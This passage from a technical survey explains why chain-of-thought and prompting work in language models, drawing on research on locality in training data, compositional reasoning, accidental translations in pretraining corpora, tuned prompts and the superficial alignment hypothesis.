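A second theorem explains why the position of the step matters. When the step comes before the answer, the errors on each part are bounded by R_n plus the description length of one function, on average over the possible choices of the other function. A model that answers first has to work out the whole combination before it writes anything. The guarantee is modest, since in the worst case the two parts together can have as many errors as a direct answer.

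OpenAI's text-davinci-003 behaved similarly when it had to reverse ten-letter strings, shift them, or swap their first and last letters. It did poorly when it had to apply two of these operations at once. Putting the steps before the answer helped more than putting them after it.

### Documents about neighbouring subjects

Wikipedia's article on France gives its capital, and the article on Paris describes the city's climate, but the France article typically doesn't mention the climate of Paris. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, use this example to argue that intermediate steps help because training text is local. Each document covers a few closely related things, and the subjects of different documents overlap. Locality differs from burstiness because it concerns which items appear together rather than how one item's appearances cluster.

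They represent the world as a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables it directly influences, along with the probabilities of those influences. The simplest case is a chain:

A → B → C

Let A be heavy rain, B a high river and C a flooded road. Weather reports mention the rain and the river, traffic reports mention the river and the road, and no document mentions the rain and the road together. If rain floods the road only by raising the river, then

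P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A)

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. Suppose the river is high on 90% of days with heavy rain and on 20% of other days, and the road floods on 80% of days with a high river and on 10% of other days. The chance of a flooded road is then

- after heavy rain, 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73%
- without heavy rain, 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24%

If it rains heavily on half of all days, the road floods on 48.5% of days overall. A model that has never seen A and C together has no direct evidence of how they are related. In practice, such models tend to give the overall frequency of C, here 48.5%, whether or not it has rained.

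A model that reasons in steps first writes down whether the river is high, then predicts the state of the road. Each attempt gives either 80% or 10%, so the estimates are right only on average. In this example, a single attempt has a mean squared error of 0.061, slightly worse than the 0.060 from always answering 48.5%. Averaging ten attempts reduces the error to 0.006. Prystawski and colleagues saw the same pattern in trained networks, where reasoning in steps increased the error with one or two attempts and reduced it when more than three were averaged.

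#### The reasoning gap

The reasoning gap is the amount by which intermediate steps reduce the error of a direct estimate. Prystawski and colleagues prove that it exists for a chain of variables when the training data show only neighbouring pairs and the loss pulls every prediction slightly towards a uniform guess. (They also assume a symmetry in the probabilities.) The direct estimate for two distant variables is then just the uniform guess. The estimate through intermediate steps is, on average,

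λ × truth + (1 − λ) × uniform guess

with λ between 0 and 1, so its squared bias is (1 − λ)² times that of the direct estimate. If each of two steps keeps 90% of the truth, λ is 0.81 and the squared bias falls to 3.6% of the direct one. With ten such steps, λ is 0.35 and the squared bias falls only to 42%.

Longer reasoning can also do harm. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) identifies conditions in which more reasoning steps keep reducing the error, others in which the benefit levels off, and others in which more steps amplify the error.

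### Local, complete and wrongly structured data

Prystawski and colleagues tested the idea on ten larger networks, each with 100 yes-or-no variables. Each training sample listed the values of one variable and its neighbours within a random distance, but each of these variables had a 20% chance of being left out. For every network, they chose 25 pairs of strongly related variables that weren't direct neighbours, and never showed both variables of a pair in the same sample. After about 920 million tokens of training, they asked the transformers to estimate one variable in each pair from the other.

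In one control condition, each sample contained nearly all the variables. In a second, the samples grouped variables by their neighbourhoods in a different network, so variables that appeared together usually had little influence on each other.

| Training data | Squared error of direct estimates for pairs seen together | Generated steps that fully connect a pair | Do steps help with pairs never seen together? |
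|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.004 | 70% | Yes |
| Nearly all variables | 0.013 | 69% | Hardly |
| Wrong neighbourhoods | 0.052 | 34% | No |

With local data, the models generated useful intermediate variables on their own and did about as well as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones. Irrelevant intermediate variables did not help, so the benefit doesn't come just from writing more text before answering. When the training data grouped variables into the wrong neighbourhoods, the models could not produce accurate steps to combine. For pairs that had appeared together in the local data, direct estimates were already almost perfect, so intermediate steps were unnecessary.

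Local data also required less training. A model trained on complete samples, with no pairs withheld, needed about 650 million tokens for its direct estimates to match those that a model trained on local data made with intermediate steps after about 200 million.

The researchers chose strongly related pairs because the overall frequency is already nearly right for weakly related ones. Their prompts had the same format as the training samples, so the experiment doesn't address the distribution mismatch. It is closest to asking a model to think step by step without showing it how. Prystawski and colleagues consider it less applicable to prompts with worked examples, which Hahn and Goyal's theory covers.

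### How well the assumptions fit real text

Hahn and Goyal assume that text reuses operations and has simple ways to repeat them. Linguists have described many constructions that do this, including lists and sentences like "Paris is the capital of France, and Rome of Italy". The length of a real task's description is unknown, and Hahn and Goyal leave measuring it to later work. Each of their artificial documents repeats a lot of its own structure but shares no vocabulary or grammar with the others, whereas real documents have most of their structure in common. The theory covers functions on a fixed set of objects, which leaves out tasks such as judging the sentiment of a new sentence.

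There is some evidence that models reuse procedures from their training text. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated which documents influenced the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. A document that influenced the answer to one maths question often had a similar influence on answers to other questions of the same type. The most influential documents often demonstrated a method in formulas or code. The answers to different factual questions depended on mostly separate sets of documents.

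Training on code is a popular explanation for chain-of-thought ability. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) cites the finding that OpenAI's code-davinci-002, trained on code, consistently outperformed text-davinci-002 on language tasks with chain-of-thought prompts, but it treats the explanation as unverified.

For locality, researchers can at least count which things appear together. *LMEnt* (2025) provides a pretraining corpus of 3.6 billion tokens with about 400 million labelled mentions of people, places and other entities, and sorts questions by how many passages contain both the subject and the answer. These counts measure co-occurrence, but the theory also requires that the things that appear together are the ones that strongly influence each other.

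### Tests in language models

Questions that combine two facts are a natural test of locality, but a model may answer one without combining the facts because the subject and the answer often appear together in its training text. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) therefore argues for excluding questions that allow this shortcut. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked where Russ's spouse was born.

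When the two facts came from separate documents, the models recalled each one but did no better than chance on the combined question unless they wrote out the intermediate step. When both facts were in the same training document, Llama could sometimes answer directly, as the locality theory predicts.

The one exception came when Llama had to combine invented facts it had learned about fictional people, such as someone's favourite programming language, with real facts from pretraining, such as who created the language. It answered about 20% of these questions correctly without writing out the steps, although the two facts had never appeared together. The researchers couldn't explain this. The training data for the fully invented facts also included worked step-by-step answers about other couples, so the experiment doesn't show that pretraining alone teaches a model to write the steps.

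Controlled pretraining gives a similar result. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models memorized single facts almost perfectly but stayed at chance on direct two-step questions about entities whose facts had never been combined in pretraining. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that enough data can overcome this difficulty, with models looking up the intermediate entities in successive layers. Locality therefore seems to increase the data needed to learn direct answers, but not to make learning them impossible.

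Steps may also help for other reasons. *Step-by-step analogical reasoning in humans and neural networks* found support for locality, but also found that similar meanings can interfere with each other in word analogies. It suggests that thinking in steps reduces this interference.

#### When recombination fails

A model that has learned the parts of a task can still fail to combine them in a new way. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on two operations, replacing each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet and moving the first letter to the end. The training data covered three of the four possible two-step sequences of these operations, with the steps written out. On the fourth, the models wrote the intermediate step correctly but got only 0.01% of the final answers right.

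This appears to contradict Hahn and Goyal, whose models could combine functions they had never seen together. The variety of the training data probably explains much of the difference. A model can easily memorize three combinations as separate routines, but when it trains on thousands of random programs, it does better by learning each function as a reusable part. Task diversity had a similar effect in the regression experiments. Zhao and colleagues also found that adding a tiny share of examples of the missing combination was enough for the models to learn it quickly.

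Ordinary pretraining often isn't enough either. Yang and colleagues' word-ending test uses a prompt that defines every ending but leaves out one combination. In 11 of 16 series of pretraining checkpoints, the model never reached the researchers' accuracy threshold. After OLMo-2 could reproduce the combinations in the prompt, it took hundreds of billions more training tokens before it favoured the missing one.

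#### Locality within the reasoning

A chain of thought can also be local in the sense that each step depends only on the last few. Imagine problems with ten stages and ten possible states at each stage. There are 10 billion routes from start to finish but only 900 transitions between neighbouring stages. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, prove that the number of random examples needed to cover a share 1 − ε of the routes is at most

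number of transitions / ε

So 900/0.05 = 18,000 examples are enough to cover 95% of the routes. The small transformers learned to reproduce most routes after training on a tiny fraction of them.

They also limited Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion weights to seeing only the prompt and the most recent part of their reasoning, less than a tenth of its average length. The models kept at least 90% of their usual accuracy on school maths problems and 65% on graduate-level science questions. In a separate experiment, a small model made its reasoning more local by restating the current equation after every operation. It solved more equations but recovered less well from errors inserted into its reasoning.

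Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, gave models finished explanations and asked only for the final answer. In one set-up with 1,500 exam questions, accuracy was 49.9% with no explanation and 84.2% with one. It was still 83.5% after shuffling the sentences and 78.3% after shuffling groups of three words. Removing explicit statements of the answer made almost no difference. These results are consistent with chaining, because the order of the steps matters most while a model is writing them. Once a text states that the river is high, a model can use that sentence to predict that the road is flooded, wherever the sentence appears in the text.

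### Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out reasoning steps without changing its weights. Current reasoning models are further trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempted solutions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Often a solution is rewarded simply for reaching the correct final answer. These models therefore learn from their own attempts as well as from their pretraining text.

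*Beyond Math and Code* (2026) rewarded models according to whether the things mentioned in their sentences also appear together in a text corpus. This raised the share of HotpotQA's multi-fact questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered exactly, without access to supporting text, from 14.4% to 22.8%. The model had the same pretraining before and after, so the pretraining distribution alone can't explain the gain.

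Local and compositional text may explain why a pretrained model produces some useful attempts for reinforcement learning to reward. It doesn't explain how the rewards change how long a model reasons or how often it checks its work, and Prystawski and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future research. The Qwen3 models also received further training in reasoning, so the locality of their solutions can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

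## Instructions, label words and tuned prompts

An instruction such as "TL;DR:" names a task without demonstrating it, and a tuned prompt doesn't contain words. Arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" come with demonstrations, but their ordinary meanings are unrelated to the task. A theory of prompting has to explain what in ordinary text makes these prompts work. The easiest case to explain is an instruction that makes the answer a likely next word.

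### Classification as sentence completion

Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, argued that many classification tasks amount to next-word prediction. To find out whether a film review is favourable, someone could compare the probabilities of ":)" and ":(" as the next token. Both will be low, because the next token in most reviews starts another sentence and might be "The". Adding "This movie is" to the end of the review makes words like "good" and "boring" much more probable, and these are better evidence of the reviewer's opinion.

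In the formal version, every word w gets a weight v(w), positive for favourable words and negative for unfavourable ones. The classifier goes by the sign of

Σ v(w) × p(w | review)

Suppose that with the true next-word probabilities, and no weight larger than B, this method has a classification loss of τ. A language model whose average next-word loss is ε above the lowest possible then has a classification loss of at most

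τ + √(2B²ε / γ)

Here γ measures how well the training text covers the task. If the reviews make up a thousandth of the training text, γ is 0.001.

A prompt helps because it allows a smaller B. The weighted sum has to reach about 1 for a confident classification. If favourable words are only one percentage point more probable than unfavourable ones after a good review, the weights must be about 100. If adding "This movie is" widens the difference to 50 points, weights of 2 are enough, and the second term of the bound becomes 50 times smaller.

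The bound is very loose because it covers the worst case, in which all of the model's errors fall on film reviews. With B at 2 and γ at 0.001, keeping the second term below 0.1 requires a model whose loss is within about a millionth of a nat of the best possible. Saunshi and colleagues also prove a version that is much tighter if the errors are similar across all kinds of text. Neither version helps much with the distribution mismatch. In the basic version, if a review followed by the prompt almost never occurs in the training text, γ is close to zero and the bound guarantees nothing.

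They tested the idea on the smallest GPT-2 by training linear classifiers on the next-word probabilities of at most 30 relevant words. Adding a prompt raised accuracy from 82.6% to 85.4% on sentences from film reviews, and from 83.8% to 86.1% on sorting news by topic. Fine-tuning the whole model without a prompt gave 91.4% on the reviews and 94.5% on the news, so a few next-word probabilities contain most of the information that these tasks need. However, the classifiers learned their weights from thousands of labelled examples, while someone who prompts a model without demonstrations has to choose the words by hand.

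### Accidental bilingual text

Sentence completion works best if the training text already contains phrases that come before the right kind of answer. GPT-2's developers pointed to translations in WebText as natural demonstrations but didn't test whether they mattered. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) looked for such translations in the 780 billion tokens used to train PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that nobody had deliberately trained to translate.

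About 1.4% of the training passages combined English with one of 44 other languages, and 0.34% contained at least one sentence with its translation, for more than 30 million pairs in total. Most of the bilingual passages contained no translations. In a sample of 100 English-French passages, 24 contained unrelated material that happened to share a page, and 21 cited names or publications in their original language.

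Some of the translations followed a label and a colon. Briakou and colleagues collected the common kinds of label and used them as prompts for the full PaLM model, without demonstrations. The table shows the French form of each label, but the results are averages over all 44 languages. Quality is measured in chrF, a 0-to-100 score based on how many short strings of letters a translation shares with a human one.

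| Label before the translation | Times found in the training data | Quality from English | Output in the right language |
|---|---|---|---|
| "French:" | 1,464 | 31.1 | 69.1% |
| "FR:" | 568 | 11.2 | 18.8% |
| "Français:" | 981 | 45.0 | 97.2% |
| "Traduction:" | 1,305 | 41.6 | 83.5% |

The usual prompt, "French:", made PaLM look much worse at translating from English than it was, largely because the model often answered in the wrong language. A label written in the target language is evidence about both the task and the language, which may be why "Français:" worked better although it was less common in the data. Labels missing from the data did very badly. The search found no language codes before translations into the 29 rarest languages, and with those codes as labels, PaLM wrote in the right language only 3.4% of the time. With five demonstrations, "French:" and "Français:" gave the same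 average quality score, 50.3.

#### Removing the translations

Briakou and colleagues then trained smaller versions of PaLM, replacing the examples that contained translations (0.5% of the training data) with other bilingual text. The BLEU scores below are for translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian.

| Model and prompt | With translations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights, no demonstrations | 12.5 | 5.1 |
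| 1 billion weights, five demonstrations | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| 8 billion weights, no demonstrations | 24.0 | 22.2 |
| 8 billion weights, five demonstrations | 30.4 | 27.4 |

The larger model lost much less, so the experiment can't show how much the full PaLM depended on accidental translations. An 8-billion-parameter model trained only on text classified as English still scored 17.3 without demonstrations. The filters had missed some non-English text, and languages that share an alphabet also share many words.

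A newer test, in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), trained models with 1.35 billion weights from scratch on English plus French, German or Spanish. Removing all bilingual documents, about 2% of the text, lowered the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU. Adding back only the documents with translations, such as thesis abstracts and dictionary pages, raised it to 20.2. Adding back only the documents that mix languages without translating raised it to just 12.4, although there were about five times as many of them.

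These prompts contained five demonstrations, so the models had plenty of evidence about which task to do, but they lacked detailed knowledge of which words correspond. For example, a model trained without bilingual documents translated "He's a hero to his kids and his wife" into good German, but changed "his kids" to "his family". Accidental translations therefore matter at this scale, but they seem to work largely by teaching vocabulary. This makes them weaker evidence that models learn to recognise a task from natural demonstrations.

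Newer models are less useful for studying this question because developers now deliberately add translated documents to the pretraining data. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) describes this as standard practice in multilingual pretraining.

### Consistent text and flexible words

Chiang and Yogatama (2026), in *Pelican Soup Framework*, propose that two general features of text are enough to explain how a model follows an instruction that nobody has written before: documents rarely contradict themselves, and many words can take on new meanings. A search for matching phrases can't explain this ability.

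The name comes from a riddle about a man who orders pelican soup and loses his mind after one sip. Players ask yes-or-no questions until they work out the story behind the riddle, and can then answer any further question about it. In the analogy, the story is the hidden task, and the answers players receive are the demonstrations.

The framework treats an instruction as a statement. For an instruction u and an input x, an output y is acceptable exactly when u, x and y can all be true together. Suppose the instruction is that "positive" means "I like the movie" and "negative" means "I dislike the movie". After an enthusiastic review, "negative" would contradict the rest of the text. A model that never produces contradictions would therefore follow any instruction, including new ones. Chiang and Yogatama call this conclusion trivial, and it follows directly from the assumption. The difficult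 question is how close a real model can come to perfect consistency after training on limited text.

#### Why "foo" can mean "good"

The second feature explains why arbitrary labels can work. "She" refers to different people in different documents, but usually keeps its meaning for a while within a document. To predict such text, a model has to infer from the context what "she" stands for. It could infer in the same way that "foo" stands for "I like the movie".

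Let z* be the correct assignment of meanings to labels, and P(z*) its prior probability under the pretraining distribution. Over T demonstrations, the framework gives

average log probability of the correct label ≥ (1/T) log P(z*)

Suppose the assignment has a prior of one in a thousand, which has a natural logarithm of −6.9. The average log probability over 16 labels is then at least −0.43, which corresponds to a typical probability of at least 65%. Over 100 labels, the typical probability is at least 93%. If the assignment is a thousand times rarer, as a reversal of "positive" and "negative" might be, the lower bound for 16 labels falls to 42%.

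This is the Bayesian argument of Xie and colleagues with a different latent variable, and it doesn't require text to come from a hidden Markov model. But it has demanding conditions of its own: the text must be perfectly consistent, the demonstrations must be independent once the meanings are known, and the model must answer with one of the labels. The last condition is needed because logic rules out a contradictory answer but not a change of subject. The bound also implies that uncertainty about reversed labels disappears as demonstrations accumulate, but in real models it levelled off.

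#### Proofs, sums and pronouns

To test the framework, Chiang and Yogatama invented a language called Calcutec, with 100 symbols and random rules such as "A and B imply C". Each paragraph was a proof with some steps missing. In every document, they replaced certain symbols with stand-in words that worked like pronouns. A six-layer transformer trained on these documents could use the stand-ins as labels for groups of symbols, including combinations that no stand-in had represented in training.

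Four demonstrations helped only a little, giving 57.1% accuracy on the easiest tasks, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy rose to 91.7% when the demonstrations included the proof steps. Chiang and Yogatama suggest that this format works better because it looks more like the training documents, so the distribution mismatch still mattered. Stand-ins that were rare in training worked about as well as common ones.

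An arithmetic experiment was meant to show how a model might handle unseen instructions. The training sums used numbers from 0 to 9 or from 6 to 15, and the test sums mixed very low numbers with very high ones. Models trained on worked steps got 75.3% of the test sums right, compared with 49.7% for models trained only on final answers. This is evidence that intermediate steps help a model recombine what it knows, as in the experiments on compositional data. It is only indirect evidence about how models handle instructions, because the prompts contained no instructions.

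The test closest to real prompting used GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights, and 16 demonstrations. In one version, each review was quoted and followed by "he thought" or "she thought", with one pronoun for each class. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Labels | Film reviews (SST-2) | Product reviews | Film reviews (MR) | Opinion or fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 63.0 | 61.7 | 59.2 | 51.0 |
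| "foo" and "bar" | 51.7 | 53.7 | 52.2 | 57.1 |
| "he" and "she" | 65.3 | 62.9 | 56.7 | 62.2 |

A small model can thus use labels unrelated to the task if they are words, such as pronouns, that constantly change what they refer to, whereas only large models had done well in earlier experiments with "foo" and "bar". But the pronoun prompts also had a different layout from the others, which could account for some of the gain, and all the scores are low. Chiang and Yogatama describe the result as a correlation. A causal test would train models on text with fewer pronouns, or with pronouns that always refer to the same thing.

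### What a tuned prompt adds to a classifier

Tuned prompts are vectors optimized by gradient descent, so they need not resemble any text. In *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?*, Wei, Xie and Ma (2021) asked what such a prompt can do that a classifier trained on the model's predictions can't. They assumed that text comes from a hidden Markov model and that pretraining has produced a perfect predictor of missing tokens. The task is to label a text according to the posterior over its first hidden state.

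A linear classifier on the predicted probabilities can always do this if no state's token distribution is a weighted combination of the others' (in matrix terms, if the columns of the emission matrix are linearly independent). The predicted probabilities are then an invertible linear function of the posterior, so another linear function can recover it. This condition fails when there are more hidden states than tokens, which Wei and colleagues consider the realistic case.

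In an example with two tokens and three states, the states "praise for the film" and "praise for the cinema" both produce the token "great", while "criticism of the film" produces "awful". The task is to decide whether praise for the film is more probable than criticism of it.

| | Text 1 | Text 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for the film | 10% | 40% |
| Praise for the cinema | 60% | 30% |
| Criticism of the film | 30% | 30% |
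| Predicted "great" | 70% | 70% |
| Predicted "great" once the prompt rules out the cinema | 25% | 57% |

The correct answer is no for the first text and yes for the second, but the model makes identical predictions for both, so no classifier that uses only those predictions can get both right. A tuned prompt can act as evidence against the irrelevant state. The remaining probabilities are then 10 to 30 in the first text and 40 to 30 in the second, so a classifier can tell the texts apart.

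Wei and colleagues prove that with a tuned prompt, the independence condition has to hold only for the states that matter to the task, provided those states are exactly the ones that can follow some set of earlier states. The proof treats the tuned vector as an invented token and assumes that the network updates on it as it would on a real token. It shows that a suitable prompt exists, but not that gradient descent will find one.

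They then trained networks on text generated by hidden Markov models with 10 tokens and 4 to 30 states. Adding 20 tuned vectors improved accuracy at every size, especially when the states outnumbered the tokens. In a variant closer to Xie and colleagues' theory, part of the hidden state stays fixed throughout the text, like the subject of a document. A classifier with attention can recover the label under weaker conditions in this variant, even without a tuned prompt, because it can concentrate on the most informative positions. Its accuracy in the experiments was nearly 100%.

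### Tasks that a prefix can't reach

Someone adapting a model has to choose between tuning a prompt and changing the weights. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, worked out when a prefix is enough for an ideal Bayesian predictor. If the target is a single task with a non-zero prior, some sequence of ordinary tokens will concentrate the posterior on it. Two kinds of target can be out of reach:

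- a mixture of several tasks, even if each was in the pretraining data
- a task that requires behaviour unlike anything in the pretraining data

For example, suppose a predictor has trained on coins whose biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After k heads in L flips, its probability of another head is (k + 1)/(L + 2). Giving it 198 flips with 39 heads would adapt it to a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. It would then predict 40/200 = 20%, and another head would raise the prediction only to 20.4%. A prefix of six flips is too short for this, since one head gives 25% and none gives 12.5%.

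Now suppose the target is a mixture of two coins, one with a 20% chance of heads and the other with an 80% chance. The ideal predictor gives weight to both until the flips show which coin is in use. But if the prior is uniform over all biases, the posterior always has a single peak, so no prefix can make 20% and 80% likely while ruling out the values between them. Some other priors do allow this, such as one that contains only these two coins.

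Genewein and colleagues trained a small transformer and an LSTM on such flips and compared ways of adapting them. For the single coin, six tuned vectors made both networks' predictions optimal, which none of the 64 possible sequences of six real flips could do. For the two-coin mixture, no prefix was good enough, even with 25 tuned vectors. Tuning all the weights worked for both networks. LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the existing weights, also worked in the transformer.

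The tuned vectors also had an effect that the Bayesian theory does not cover. In an untrained transformer, they produced nearly optimal predictions on the two-coin mixture for the first 50 flips, the length used in tuning, but the predictions quickly got worse after that. A tuned prompt that works is therefore weak evidence that the pretraining data contained the task, because the prompt may be exploiting the architecture.

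Other researchers have proved that for any function that doesn't change too abruptly, some transformer can approximate it with a tuned prompt. As *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out, those proofs use transformers whose weights were designed for the purpose, so they don't show that a pretrained model can do the same.

### Separating pretraining from instruction training

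The assistants most people use have had post-training, or further training on instructions and preferred answers. When such a model follows an instruction, either pretraining or post-training could be responsible. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and post-training mainly teaches it which format to use.

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, 2024) reports that models trained only on responses, without the instructions that prompted them, still learned to follow instructions. This training could not have taught them which response goes with which instruction, so they probably learned that in pretraining. Models trained on instructions and responses from one narrow field, such as poetry, also followed other instructions, such as requests for recipes. Even adjusting a pretrained model's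 next-word probabilities with a few hand-written rules was enough to produce instruction following.

*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) suggests that the connection comes from question-and-answer threads, such as those on Stack Exchange. A direct test would be to remove such threads and pretrain again, as Shao and colleagues did with translations.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure the contribution of each stage. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score, and compare it with and without access to a model:

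information in the model = C(task) − C(task | model)

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so the researchers looked for short programs that work, which gives an upper limit on its length. They tested SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, two families of openly available models, on maths problems, translation and instruction following.

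Pretraining made high scores possible, but the best scores typically required programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, much shorter programs reached the same scores. By comparison, a prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds at most about 200 bytes. Post-training may therefore let an ordinary prompt draw out abilities the pretrained model already had. But program length can't fully distinguish this from teaching the model something new, which would also shorten the program.

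Evidence from inside the networks partly supports the hypothesis. *Represented but misread* (November 2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property in a model's internal vectors. At the positions of the text being judged, probes trained on a pretrained model also worked on its post-trained version, and vice versa. From the middle layers onward, swapping the text's vectors between the two versions did not change the model's judgment. Post-training affected the positions after the text, where the model prepares its answer. In some models, including Gemma 3, less information was available at the answer position after post-training, so the hypothesis is a better description of how these models represent a text than of the models as a whole.
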